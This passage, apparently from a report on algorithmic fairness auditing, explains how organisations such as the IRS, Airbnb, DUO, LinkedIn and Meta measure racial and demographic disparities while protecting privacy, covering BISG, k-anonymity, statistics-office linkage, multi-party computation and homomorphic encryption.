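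The IRS selected most of these audits by computer, without using race. To find out why the disparity arose, the researchers used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers to simulate other ways of selecting claimants. A program designed to find wrongly claimed credits picked Black claimants more often than others. One designed to find the most unpaid tax of any kind picked them less often, because the claimants with the most unpaid tax tended to have business income and were disproportionately not Black. The second program would also have detected more unpaid tax, though each audit would have cost more.

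In May 2023, IRS Commissioner Daniel Werfel told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's initial work supported the study's conclusion that Black taxpayers may face more audits than expected from their share of the population. He added that the IRS had used estimated race only to study past audits and would never use it to choose whom to audit. A later letter, *Commissioner Werfel Letter on Audit Disparity Issues*, reports that internal work at the IRS and the Treasury had "validated" the study's general findings.

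The agency then cut audits of people claiming the credit by 53%, from 183,607 in fiscal year 2023 to 86,521 in 2024, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration. It also introduced a new scoring model and developed two experimental ones, one of which tests the researchers' suggestion about business income. Part of the problem was that the agency's records linking children to their parents lacked Social Security numbers for Black and Hispanic fathers more often than for White fathers, which made eligible claims harder to confirm.

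Halving the number of audits means fewer Black taxpayers are audited, but the ratio between the groups' audit rates stays the same if the IRS selects taxpayers as before. Only a new estimate of the disparity can show whether selection has become more even. The IRS planned to make one with BIFSG once most audits under the new model had closed, but TIGTA found that it had set no target for reducing the disparity. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

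### Calibration and context

Researchers have since tried to improve the probabilities. Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 60% of the people assigned a 60% chance of being Black are Black. The tax researchers found signs that BIFSG set the probabilities too low for people claiming the credit. They corrected the probabilities with a linear adjustment based on the North Carolina voters, and their disparity estimates hardly changed. This kind of correction requires knowing the true attribute for only some of the people, provided they resemble the rest.

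Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues also use the outcome under audit to infer race. In the earlier example of 200 loan applicants, 30% of applicants in the high-income neighbourhood belong to group b, but the share is 33% (24 of 73) among those the lender approved and 22% (6 of 27) among those it refused. An auditor who assigns everyone there a 30% chance of belonging to group b ignores this difference, which can bias the estimated disparity.

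Their first method, contextual BISG, replaces the racial mix of a place with the mix among people in that place who had the same outcome:

P(r | g, s, y) ∝ P(r | g, y) × P(s | r)

Here y is the outcome, such as approval, and ∝ means that the products must still be scaled to add up to 1. The surname table still comes from the census, but the census doesn't record who got a loan, so the researchers estimate P(r | g, y) from a sample of people whose race is known. They blend this sample with census counts so that a handful of cases in one neighbourhood can't dominate the result. A tuning parameter sets how much weight the census gets.

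The second method trains a machine-learning model to predict race from the outcome, an existing estimate such as BISG's, and any other relevant facts. In tests on home-loan and voter data, the two methods estimated disparities substantially better than existing proxies.

Contextual BISG still assumes that surnames are unrelated to place and outcome among people of the same race, so it does not solve the Koreatown problem. Both methods also need a sample that records race alongside the outcome. Voter files in some states provide such a sample for studying party registration. A credit card company would have to find people willing to state their race, or use a sample from mortgage lending, where the applicants and decisions are different.

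## Asking people and giving the answers to an independent body

Even the best methods of inferring race need some people to state theirs. An audit could instead ask everyone. People know their own identity, and asking lets them decide whether to take part and how to describe themselves. Badrinarayanan and colleagues at LinkedIn accepted part of this argument. They considered guessing members' backgrounds from the affiliations they express on the site, but dropped the idea because they did not want to "assign" a race to anyone and because affiliations are unreliable evidence. Their system instead recalculates BISG probabilities for each measurement and never stores them.

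A loan applicant who is asked for demographic data may reasonably fear that the lender will hold the answer against them. According to Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that studies responsible uses of AI, the history of discrimination makes marginalised communities wary of sharing such data, although some have also called for its collection because they cannot expose discrimination without it. Companies also have reason to avoid asking, since they may face legal trouble if they learn of a disparity and have no plan to fix it.

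An independent body could at least address the applicant's fear that their answer will influence the lender's decision. It would collect the answers, receive the lender's decisions labelled by code number, and send back only the approval rate for each group. The lender's staff would never see an individual's answer, so they could not use it in a decision.

The two arrangements with the fullest public record both rely on an outside body, but neither involves asking people about themselves. Airbnb has strangers judge a guest's race from a photo and a first name. A Dutch audit of student grants used records that the national statistics office already held.

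### How Airbnb labels its guests

Airbnb wanted to know whether hosts reject guests they perceive as Black more often than guests they perceive as white. Because this kind of discrimination depends on the host's perception, Basu, Berman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data*, set out to measure perceived race. A stranger's impression is arguably better evidence of that than the guest's own answer. They decided against BISG because preliminary internal research found it too inaccurate to measure the gap precisely, and against facial analysis software because they thought it needed more scrutiny from civil rights and privacy groups.

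The process, which Airbnb calls Project Lighthouse, has six steps:

1. Airbnb's anti-discrimination team counts how many of each US guest's booking requests hosts accepted and rejected. At this stage the team can see whose counts they are.
2. A program blurs the counts, gives each guest a random row number in place of the account number, and discards the link between the two numbers.
3. The same program writes a separate file containing each guest's row number, first name and profile photo. It encrypts this file so that only the outside partner can open it.
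4. The partner's raters look at each photo and name and choose a race from a fixed list. They see no booking results, and the partner may not tell them that the client is Airbnb.
5. The partner sends back the row numbers and labels, encrypted so that only the anti-discrimination team can read them.
6. The team's software joins the labels to the blurred counts, alters some labels to protect people, and deletes the row numbers. A data scientist then calculates the gap.

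The partner therefore supplies only the labels, and Airbnb's own staff produce the protected table. The stored data deletes itself after 30 days.

### k-anonymity and p-sensitivity in five rows

Basu and colleagues illustrate the blurring with five guests. The counts below are theirs, and the labels for guests 3 and 4 are invented to complete the example.

| Guest | Accepted, rejected | After blurring | Rater's label | Stored label |
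|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1.5 | White | White |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 1.5 | White | Black |
| 3 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | Black | Black |
| 4 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | White | White |
| 5 | 11, 1 | removed | – | – |

Even with the names deleted, an employee could identify guest 5 by looking up the guest's bookings, because only one row has 11 acceptances and one rejection. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of potentially identifying values appears in at least k rows. To reach k = 2 here, the program gives guests 1 and 2 the average of their rejections and removes guest 5, who is too unlike the others to be grouped. Someone who knows guest 1's booking history can then narrow the search to two rows at best.

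The raters labelled both guests white, so the employee learns guest 1's perceived race from the two rows without knowing which row is guest 1's. A second rule, p-sensitivity, requires every group of matching rows to contain at least p different labels. For p = 2, the program picks one of the two rows at random and changes its label. Here it changes guest 2's label to Black.

Both protections can distort the result. Averaging leaves the total number of rejections unchanged, but removing guest 5 lowers the overall acceptance rate from 74% to 55%. Among the four remaining guests, hosts accepted 67% of the Black guest's requests and 50% of the white guests' requests. Changing the label makes both rates 55%, which removes the 17-point gap.

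The damage is much smaller in a large dataset, where most guests have made only a few requests and many have identical counts. Basu and colleagues chose k of at least 5 and p = 2. In most of their simulations with k at that level, fewer than 1% of guests belonged to a group with a single label. With 400,000 requests and a true improvement of one percentage point in the gap, the average estimate of that improvement was 3.4% too small at k = 5 and 11.3% too small at k = 100. The smallest change an experiment could reliably detect rose by up to 20% at k = 5, which Airbnb can offset by running experiments for longer.

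Airbnb still uses the system and has extended it beyond booking requests. *Measuring Data Quality for Project Lighthouse* (Bloomston, Burke and colleagues, 2025) replaces the custom simulations with scores for how well the blurring preserves each column. One score is the correlation between a column's values before and after blurring. In the five-row table it is 1.00 for acceptances and 0.58 for rejections. The calculation skips removed rows, so acceptances get a perfect score even though the table no longer includes the guest who had most of them. The team also scores the whole dataset to make up for such limitations.

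### What Lighthouse found and what it could leak

Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) reports its main results as booking success rates, the share of attempts to reserve a home that end in a confirmed booking. In 2021 the rate was 91.4% for guests perceived to be Black and 94.1% for guests perceived to be white, based on a random sample of 750,000 requests, according to Fortune (2022). By 2023 the rates were 94.8% and 96.2%, so the gap narrowed from 2.7 to 1.4 percentage points. Airbnb attributes the improvement partly to letting more guests use Instant Book, which doesn't require the host's approval, and to making pending requests more prominent so that fewer went unanswered.

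The progress looks smaller when measured by failed bookings. Black guests' bookings failed about 46% more often than white guests' in 2021 and about 37% more often in 2023. The percentage-point gap narrowed largely because failures fell for everyone.

The partner is the most likely source of a leak because it holds names, photos and race labels together. A dishonest employee could match the photos to public profiles elsewhere. Basu and colleagues rate the likelihood of this as high and the harm as medium. The partner could not reveal anyone's booking history because it never receives that data.

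Airbnb's own team could do more damage. A member could join the labels to the counts before the software alters any labels, which would expose guests in groups where everyone has the same label. A member could also rewrite the program to save the link between row numbers and accounts, which would expose everyone. Basu and colleagues consider both unlikely. Airbnb promises users that it removes everything tying a label to an account before the team receives the labels, but it can keep that promise only if nobody tampers with the program. The designers have suggested having the partner alter the labels, or splitting the team so that no one can access both halves of the data.

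Airbnb also controls the terms. It hires the partner, reviews its security every year and decides which labels the raters may choose. The partner could not carry out its own audit, because the contract bars it from using the data for anything else. Guests can opt out of the project, but they cannot check or correct their label, because the system is built so that nobody can find it.

### Linking decisions to a statistics office's records

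DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, gives more to students who live away from their parents. It used to look for cheats with a risk score based on a student's type of education, age and distance from the parental home. Officials worked down a list ranked by this score and chose whom to investigate, often with a home visit. According to Algorithm Audit, a Dutch nonprofit that tests algorithms for bias, journalists asked lawyers in 2023 about the students they were defending against DUO and learned that 367 out of 376 had a migration background.

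DUO could not check this against its own files because it does not record students' origins. Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education* attributes this to the GDPR. The education ministry hired the consulting firm PwC to investigate, and PwC had to rely on the share of people with a migration background in each student's neighbourhood, according to a paper from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

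Statistics Netherlands, known as CBS, had better information. The audit that followed went like this:

1. DUO sent CBS the citizen numbers of the students, along with their education, age, distance from home, risk category and the outcome of any check or appeal.
2. CBS linked these files to its own records of where the students and their parents were born.
3. CBS counted students by origin within 1,401 groups, such as everyone in a given risk category. It rounded the counts to the nearest ten and released figures only for groups of more than ten people.
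4. Algorithm Audit analysed the totals and put its code online.

DUO never learned any student's origin, and the auditors saw no individual records. Only CBS saw everything. The sensitive data stayed at CBS, and the decisions were sent there. This matters legally too, because a company that relies on the AI Act's exception for bias testing may not give anyone else its sensitive data.

Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) covers more than 300,000 grant recipients from five years between 2014 and 2022. Its main results concern the 248,650 students who were receiving the grant on 1 February 2014. Of these, 22% had a non-European migration background, meaning they or a parent was born outside Europe. The risk score put them in the high-risk class 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin, and officials picked them for a home visit 6.2 times as often. They were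 3.0 times as likely to receive a visit in which officials found nothing wrong.

The score explains only part of this. It assigned more risk to students on lower vocational courses and to those living near their parents, and both groups included many students of non-European background. But even among students rated high-risk, officials selected those of non-European background 5.5 times as often as those of Dutch origin. The auditors found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. They thought the work instructions might have contributed, for instance by ruling out visits to student houses, but they did not investigate the cause.

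These figures cover every recipient on the chosen date, so they have no sampling error and don't rely on estimates of anyone's origin. The education ministry said in a letter to parliament that the bias now appeared even stronger than PwC's work had suggested, although the two methods were not directly comparable (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, 2024).

The records were not enough to determine whether students of non-European background misused the grant more often. DUO found more misuse among them, but it had also scrutinized them much more and had done too few random checks to correct for that. Birthplace is also a rough measure of identity, because a student whose grandparents were immigrants counts as Dutch even if the student or a suspicious official might say otherwise.

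The minister had already apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024, based on PwC's report. Following the results, a Dutch court ruled in October that evidence from a discriminatory checking process was invalid, and in November the minister announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students.

A leak at CBS would be worse than one at Airbnb's partner, because CBS had each student's identity, origin and fraud record in one place. The published tables carry a smaller risk. Someone could isolate a few students by subtracting one group's figures from those of an overlapping group, but rounding makes that harder.

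### Could an intermediary do this for everyone?

Few organisations could copy the Dutch audit exactly. It needed a statistics office with birth records for nearly the whole student population and a shared identity number to link them by. CBS reports that it works for third parties as well as government bodies, under rules in force since July 2020, and that a "competitive neutrality officer" monitors how those rules are applied. But birth records don't show religion or sexual orientation, so someone would have to ask people about those.

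The British government has looked into creating independent bodies to hold demographic data. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then its advisory body on data and AI, commissioned a survey of public attitudes and a technical study, and held four workshops with legal and ethical experts. CDEI's *Enabling responsible access to demographic data to make AI systems fairer*, published in 2023, describes two promising approaches, data intermediaries and proxies. *The future of ethical data sharing*, a commentary from the technology trade association techUK, explains that such an intermediary would collect and manage demographic data for many organisations under its own governance rules.

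There is little sign that any such body operates at scale in 2026. Existing intermediaries mostly do other jobs, such as managing patients' health records or helping gig workers get the data platforms hold on them. A demographic intermediary would have to persuade many people to register before it was useful to any company, and those who declined might differ from those who agreed. It would also need paying customers, and companies with no duty to test for bias have little reason to pay for its services.

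### When the audited body pays

The main objection to calling these arrangements independent is also about money. An auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient with the client, and a client can limit the questions or suppress the report. Airbnb hired its partner, and DUO both commissioned Algorithm Audit and requested the data from CBS.

The best reply is that the client's funding matters less if the client does not control the data or its release. DUO ordered the audit but could not alter CBS's figures, and the results embarrassed it. CBS publishes all its statistics to everyone at the same time, whoever funds them, although here DUO and the auditors had the tables on 6 May 2024 and the public got them on 21 May. Once the tables and code were public, anyone could redo the analysis. The ministry had hired PwC separately, the data protection authority was conducting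 its own investigation, and parliament had passed a motion asking CBS to examine the link between the risk criteria and nationality.

That is good evidence that a paid auditor can report bad news, but DUO ordered the audit only after journalists had exposed the problem, and parliament was watching. Airbnb volunteered its findings, including unflattering ones, and invited outside experts to criticise the design. Two of them, from the auditing firm O'Neil Risk Consulting, worked out an attack on one way of achieving p-sensitivity, which Airbnb's method avoids. But reviewing the design did not let the experts check the results, because only Airbnb's anti-discrimination team has access to the tables. After 30 days, even that team can no longer recalculate the gap from them.

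## Computing on data that no single party can read

The Dutch audit of student grants relied on a statistics office that could see each student's origin and fraud record together. Cryptographers argue that nobody needs to see both. In multi-party computation (MPC), several organisations each hold scrambled data, carry out an agreed series of calculations and learn only the final result, such as each group's approval rate.

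MPC also gives the parties the exact answer they would have got from the original records, because it doesn't alter the data, whereas Airbnb's blurring can shift the measured gap. This is partly why He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026), in *Co-designing for Compliance*, chose MPC for monitoring recruitment, where employers often have few applicants to compare and added noise distorts the results more. They cite the Boston Women's Workforce Council, which uses MPC to measure pay gaps by sex and race while keeping each participant's data confidential.

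### Adding numbers that nobody can see

The basic technique is secret sharing. Suppose three people want to find out how many of them belong to group b without revealing who does. Their answers are 1, 0 and 1, where 1 means yes. Each person picks a random number, called a mask. They send their answer plus the mask to one organisation, and the negative of the mask to another. Here the masks are 57, 12 and 80.

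| | Answer | Share sent to organisation 1 | Share sent to organisation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 58 | −57 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 12 | −12 |
| Person 3 | 1 | 81 | −80 |
| Total | 2 | 151 | −149 |

Each organisation adds up its column and announces only the total. Subtracting one total from the other cancels the masks and leaves 151 − 149 = 2, the number of people in group b. Organisation 1 cannot tell whether 58 is 1 + 57 or 0 + 58, and organisation 2 has only random numbers that the three people chose independently of their answers.

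With ordinary whole numbers, a share can still reveal something about a person's answer. If masks run from 0 to 100, a share of 101 must come from someone who answered 1. Real protocols avoid this by working modulo a large number, which means the count returns to zero when it reaches that number, as hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 101, person 1's shares become 58 and 44, which add to 102 and wrap round to 1. Each share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, whichever answer the person gave. The modulus has to be larger than any total the parties want to compute, so real systems use a much bigger one.

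### From a headcount to a selection rate

An employer's selection rate for group b is the number of shortlisted applicants in the group divided by the group's total number of applicants. To count the shortlisted members, the organisations have to multiply two numbers for each applicant, one for group membership and one for the shortlisting decision, and then add up the products.

Each organisation can add shares on its own, but multiplying two hidden numbers, x and y, takes cooperation. One standard method uses two random numbers prepared in advance, a and b, and their product c. The organisations hold all three only as shares. They reveal x − a and y − b to each other, which tells them nothing about x and y because a and b are random. They then use the identity

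xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b)

Every term on the right is either public or a hidden number multiplied by a public one, so each organisation can work out its own share of xy. For example, if x = 1, y = 1, a = 5 and b = 8, then the public differences are −4 and −7, and the sum is 40 − 32 − 35 + 28 = 1. The organisations need fresh random numbers for every multiplication.

They also need an equality test, which turns a hidden code for someone's group into a hidden 1 or 0. Suppose the code G is 1 for group a, 2 for group b and −1 for people who didn't answer. Then (G + 1)(G − 1) / 3 equals 1 if G is 2, and 0 if G is 1 or −1. This takes one multiplication of hidden numbers. The same method works for systems with many codes, but the calculations are longer.

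| Applicant | Hidden code | Shortlisted | In group b | In group b and shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The selection rate for group b is 1/3. The employer knows the shortlisting column, but nobody sees the codes or the last two columns.

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) hides the inputs, but the result can still reveal information about them. If an employer shortlists one person out of five and learns that group b's selection rate is above zero, it knows that person belongs to group b. Designers therefore set minimum group sizes or add noise to the results.

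### What homomorphic encryption adds

With secret sharing, the organisations have to exchange messages every time they multiply hidden numbers. Homomorphic encryption lets one organisation do the arithmetic alone, on values that only another organisation can decrypt. The idea resembles multiplying 10³ by 10⁴ to get 10⁷, which adds the exponents. If a cipher hides numbers in exponents and scrambles the rest, anyone can add two hidden numbers by multiplying their encrypted forms, without learning either number.

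This kind of encryption, called additive, also allows a hidden number to be multiplied by a known one. It can't be used to multiply two hidden numbers, divide, or find which of two hidden numbers is larger. Fully homomorphic encryption can handle any calculation but needs much more computation.

Additively homomorphic encryption is enough for many audits, because one party often has the demographic data and the other has the outcomes. Suppose three people have a 20%, 70% and 50% probability of belonging to group b, and their outcomes are 1, 0 and 1. The party with the probabilities receives the encrypted outcomes. The encryption works on whole numbers, so this party multiplies the outcomes by 2, 7 and 5, then adds the results to get an encrypted 7. The weights add up to 14, so the estimated rate for group b is 7/14, or 50%.

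### A protocol for job applicants

He and colleagues include computer scientists, lawyers and staff of InfoJobs, a Spanish recruitment platform. They wanted a protocol that a recruiter could lawfully use to monitor ethnicity, and when they wrote, the EU was still negotiating its wider exception for bias testing. That left the applicant's explicit consent under the GDPR, which is valid only if the person is free to refuse. Someone who wants a job may not feel free to refuse the employer, so the protocol has an independent third party do the asking, such as a research centre or a non-profit organisation. It works like this:

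1. The recruitment platform sends each candidate to a page run by the third party, identifying them only by a code number.
2. The candidate states their ethnicity, or whatever else the survey asks about, or declines.
3. The third party turns the answer into a number and splits it into two shares. It sends one share to the employer, keeps the other and deletes the original answer.
4. The employer supplies its rankings and hiring decisions, and the two sides jointly compute the results for each group.

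If a candidate declines to answer, the third party splits a dummy value of −1 instead. The employer receives a random-looking number for every candidate, so it cannot tell who answered and cannot penalize anyone for refusing. The equality test removes the dummy values from the selection rates.

The third party still sees each answer in readable form before splitting it, and candidates have to trust it to delete the original. The three people in the earlier example avoided this by choosing their own masks.

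He and colleagues are inconsistent about when the third party asks candidates. Their legal argument relies on candidates giving consent only after they learn the hiring decision, when their answer can no longer affect it. In their technical description, however, candidates are sent to the third party's page as soon as they apply. Asking after the decision puts less pressure on candidates, but someone who has just been turned down may be less willing to help. The researchers leave open how the decision affects candidates' willingness to answer.

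Besides overall selection rates, the protocol can compare selection rates among qualified candidates only, or how much of recruiters' attention each group receives, given that recruiters look mostly at the top of a ranked list. It can also produce results for combined groups, such as women over 37, by multiplying the membership numbers for the two groups.

To check accuracy, the researchers invented pools of 10 to 10,000 candidates with built-in penalties for women and older people. They computed the results with and without the protocol, and the answers differed by about 10⁻⁹ on average because of rounding when the protocol performs operations such as division.

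InfoJobs' staff then ran the system on 1,778,532 real applications, which 687,638 candidates had submitted for 8,429 jobs between January and June 2024. The run took about 46 minutes and used only age and gender, which candidates had already chosen to give the platform and which the GDPR doesn't class as special categories. The company also acted as the third party and generated both sets of shares itself, so it could already read everything the protocol is meant to hide from it.

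The run is good evidence that the calculations are fast enough for regular monitoring. It provides no evidence of how many candidates would tell an outside body their ethnicity, or how well two separate organisations could operate the system together. He and colleagues chose age and gender because asking about ethnicity would probably have limited them to a small pilot.

Building the system took a data scientist about five months, with help from colleagues. Most of that time went into combining the company's databases and designing the dashboard, and the team found interpreting the results harder than computing them. EU law sets no numerical threshold for discrimination, whereas an American rule of thumb treats a selection rate below 80% of another group's as a warning sign.

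An exact calculation can also give an uncertain answer when the group is small. For a group of 20 candidates with a selection rate of 30%, the formula that He and colleagues suggest gives a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. With 2,000 candidates, the margin falls to about 2 points.

### How LinkedIn matches race estimates to results

Few LinkedIn members have answered the company's voluntary survey about race, so LinkedIn relies mainly on BISG, using ZIP codes for location. Badrinarayanan and colleagues described its system in 2024. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that LinkedIn now uses to test its products.

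The survey alone would have been a poor guide to the membership. Among respondents, 34.6% of White members and 33.4% of Black members held senior roles. Badrinarayanan and colleagues estimated the same shares at 23.3% and 21.9% for a random sample of US members. The two populations aren't directly comparable, but the difference suggests that survey respondents tend to be more senior.

The team tried to correct for such differences statistically. The corrected results showed the right direction of a disparity, but its size was hard to estimate accurately, and every AI system would have needed its own correction. The team then considered copying all the data to one isolated location, which would have meant storing sensitive records and analysing them in readable form.

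Another rejected plan was to add random errors to the survey answers, store them encrypted and decrypt them for each test under strict access controls. Staff would still have worked with readable data, and LinkedIn would have deliberately recorded the wrong race for some members. The team also ruled out fully homomorphic encryption of the whole dataset because it required too much computation.

In the chosen design, LinkedIn's responsible AI team, called the tester, prepares the race estimates, and its product team has the scores and outcomes from the AI system under test. To match their records without showing each other which members they have, the teams use commutative encryption, which gives the same result whichever team encrypts first. Raising a number to a secret power works this way. If the member number is 5 and the teams' keys are 3 and 7, then (5³)⁷ and (5⁷)³ are both 5²¹. LinkedIn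 uses a version that is much harder to reverse.

A test proceeds as follows:

1. The tester replaces each survey answer with a different one with a probability of 5.26%, then combines the answers with BISG estimates. It also lowers any probability above 82.5% by a random amount, so that survey answers don't stand out as certainties.
2. Each team creates its own secret keys, which exist only in the computer's working memory and which it deletes by the end of the test.
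3. The tester encrypts the member numbers and race probabilities, sends them to the product team and deletes its readable copy.
4. The product team encrypts the member numbers a second time, shuffles the rows and sends them back.
5. The product team encrypts its own member numbers and test results, and sends those too.
6. The tester adds its own layer of encryption to the product team's member numbers, matches the two tables and deletes the member numbers.
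7. The tester decrypts the race probabilities and uses them to weight the encrypted results, as in the example with three people.
8. The product team decrypts the totals and calculates the rate for each group.

Before the last step, the tester multiplies both parts of each group's fraction by the same random number. If that number is 9, the 7 and 14 in the earlier example become 63 and 126. The rate is still 50%, but the product team doesn't learn the original totals.

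The tester in this system reads race estimates twice, first with member numbers attached and later without them. It never sees an individual's test result, and the product team never sees an individual's race estimate. The second reading may be a weak point because a rare surname in a particular ZIP code may produce a set of six probabilities that no other member has. A tester who recalculated the estimates might then work out that this member was in the test. Badrinarayanan and colleagues listed keeping the probabilities encrypted throughout as future work, but the 2026 version still decrypts them.

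Additive encryption also restricts what LinkedIn can calculate. The product team has to do all sorting and comparing before it encrypts its data, and all division after it decrypts the totals. The usual formulas for statistical uncertainty require squaring numbers, which the encryption doesn't allow, so the tester draws 1,000 random samples from the encrypted table and repeats the calculation on each.

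Because nobody can inspect the intermediate values, a mistake in adapting a formula could go unnoticed. Osoba and colleagues therefore tested their most complicated measure on 40,000 invented searches with known answers, and the encrypted calculation was correct to within 0.0003. Speed was not a serious problem. In the 2024 benchmarks, the system processed two tables of a million rows each in about 8 minutes and two of 20 million rows in under an hour. But testing and debugging cost at least ten times as much as for comparable software run by a single party.

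### What LinkedIn found

Osoba and colleagues report on two AI systems, one of which ranks members. They tested it by comparing neighbours in its rankings. If members of one group regularly turn out to be more relevant than the people placed just above them, the system is ranking that group too low. The team compared Black, Hispanic and Native American members with everyone else and found no statistically significant sign of this in the top six places.

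They merged the groups because the test needs many neighbouring pairs of every combination, and keeping six separate groups would have left too few of each. Merging makes it easier to detect a disadvantage that all three groups share, but it could also hide a bias against Black members if the system favoured Hispanic members.

The other system recommends items to members, and the test measured whether the recommendations were equally good for each of six racial and ethnic groups. LinkedIn rated the system as having low bias because the groups' confidence intervals all overlapped. But every group's quality score was below 80% of the score for the system's full test data. The groups can't all score below the average of the population they make up, so the members in the test must have differed from the system's users as a whole. The likely reason is that LinkedIn leaves out members outside the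 United States, where BISG doesn't work, and members in some states because of local privacy laws.

Overlapping intervals are also a lenient standard. Suppose two groups score 50 and 55, each with a margin of error of 3 points. Their intervals, 47 to 53 and 52 to 58, overlap. Yet if the estimates are independent, the margin of error for the difference is about 4.2 points, so the 5-point gap is statistically significant. LinkedIn's intervals also leave out any error in the race estimates.

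*An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (2026) examined the search tool for recruiters and found that rankings fluctuated more over several days for some demographic groups than for others, which can affect whether recruiters notice a candidate. This doesn't contradict LinkedIn's own results, since the tests measured different things and possibly different systems. The outside auditors had only the search results and had to infer race and gender from them. LinkedIn's protocol would not have helped them, because only teams inside the company take part in it.

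### Meta's survey and its housing ads

Meta designed a system that involves outsiders. *How Meta is working to assess fairness in relation to race* (Alao, Bogen and colleagues, 2021) described methods the company was then piloting. In July 2022, Meta announced a voluntary survey asking Instagram users in the United States about their race or ethnicity. According to Meta's *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people’s privacy* (2022), an outside survey provider would record each answer under a random number without knowing whose account it belonged to. Meta would know which account each number belonged to but would not have the answers.

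The survey provider would split the answers into shares, send them to several institutions, including Northeastern University and Texas Southern University, and delete the originals within 30 days. To test a product, Meta would send the institutions an encrypted result for each random number. They would compute the total for a group, add noise and return the noisy total, which is all Meta would learn. The institutions could recover a person's answer only if all of them combined their shares, and even then they would not know whose it was. There is little public information about what the survey found or whether it is still running.

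More is known about Meta's ad-delivery system, which uses BISG rather than survey answers. In June 2022 the US government sued the company, alleging that the algorithms choosing which users saw housing ads discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. Meta settled that month, paid a $115,054 penalty and agreed to change how it delivers such ads, according to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*.

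The resulting Variance Reduction System compares the groups that see an ad with the groups that could have seen it. If men and women in the eligible audience each account for half of all ad views, but men account for 40% of one housing ad's views, the variance is 10%, the share of views that would have to move from women to men to restore the balance. The system adjusts Meta's bids for ad space to reduce the variance. It uses noisy group totals and does not use any individual's race. The Justice Department reported that by the end of 2023 Meta had to keep the variance at or below 10% for 91.7% of housing ads by sex and 81.0% by estimated race, counting only ads with at least 1,000 views.

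The outside firm Guidehouse checks whether Meta meets its targets for reducing discrimination in ad delivery. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, point out that Meta pays the firm and gives it only totals for each ad. Guidehouse can repeat the arithmetic, but it has little way to check whether the totals are right. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) has a similar limitation, because it computes correctly on whatever records the parties enter, including false ones.

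Imana and colleagues ran their own test by buying pairs of identical ads, one with the system applied and one without. The system reduced the variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. The researchers also criticise the target for counting views instead of people, since Meta could meet it by showing an ad repeatedly to the same users.

Court oversight of the settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026. Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, but it is unclear from the public record whether Meta has kept the system running since then.

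## Leaving people unclassified and testing with invented cases

LinkedIn's and Meta's systems hide each person's race from the staff who test the products, but they still assign each person a race, based on a survey answer or a BISG estimate. Some people object to this however well the company protects the data. Privacy and justice advocates worry about how the labels affect the people they describe. Others think governments and employers should stop sorting people by race. Testing with invented cases partly addresses both objections because it doesn't require any real person's race.

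### Harms that encryption does not prevent

In 2022 Apple began letting iPhone users in some US states store a digital copy of their driver's licence. The state has to approve each request, and Apple wanted to know whether the outcomes differed by age or sex. It asks users whether they will share these details, does the calculations on their phones, adds random noise and collects only totals. Apple described this design at two meetings of outside experts organised by Partnership on AI, which Apple co-founded and helps fund.

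In *Eyes Off My Data*, Villeneuve, Park and McCullough report that the experts liked several features, such as Apple's 90-day limit on using the data. But they concluded that protecting privacy was "on its own, insufficient".

Their first concern was that the categories can misdescribe people. A system that guesses race from skin tone may label an Asian person White. A form that offers only "man" and "woman" has no right answer for someone who is neither. Encryption keeps these labels secret but doesn't make them more accurate. Inferring a label also takes away people's chance to say who they are. Partnership on AI therefore recommends letting people state their own identity or check the inferred label, neither of which Airbnb's guests can do.

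The experts also worried about reuse. Villeneuve and colleagues give the example of a risk score that the US government developed to guide programmes for reducing reoffending among prisoners. The government later used it to help decide prison transfers, with racially unequal results. Cryptography can stop staff from reading individual records, but it doesn't determine which calculations an organisation runs. A company that can compute loan approvals by race could use the same software to find out which races respond to an advertisement for expensive credit. Even if no records leak, accurate totals can reinforce a stereotype about a group.

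Privacy protection solves some of these problems. Someone living where gay sex is a crime may be more willing to answer truthfully if the answer never leaves their phone in a traceable form. The experts thought audits needed some demographic data, but that an organisation should have a specific purpose and a plan for using the data before asking for it.

### Objections to sorting people by race

The other objection rests on the principle that institutions should treat people as individuals, not as instances of racial types. Eidelson examines this principle, which underlies the US Supreme Court's "colorblind" approach, in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*. He points out that the Court has said almost nothing about what treating someone as an individual means.

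Law & Liberty's *Is It Time to Stop Asking About Race?* argues that the government should "just stop" collecting racial data because the data has little value and encourages discrimination. Early (2026) makes a similar complaint in *President Trump Can Stop Racial Profiling Immediately*, a Cato Institute article, arguing that federal statistics have helped officials target racial groups. These critics also object to the categories themselves. Bernstein (2024) notes that the official definition of "Hispanic" left out Brazilians but included Americans of Spanish descent. The critics would rather have no categories than follow privacy advocates in asking for better ones.

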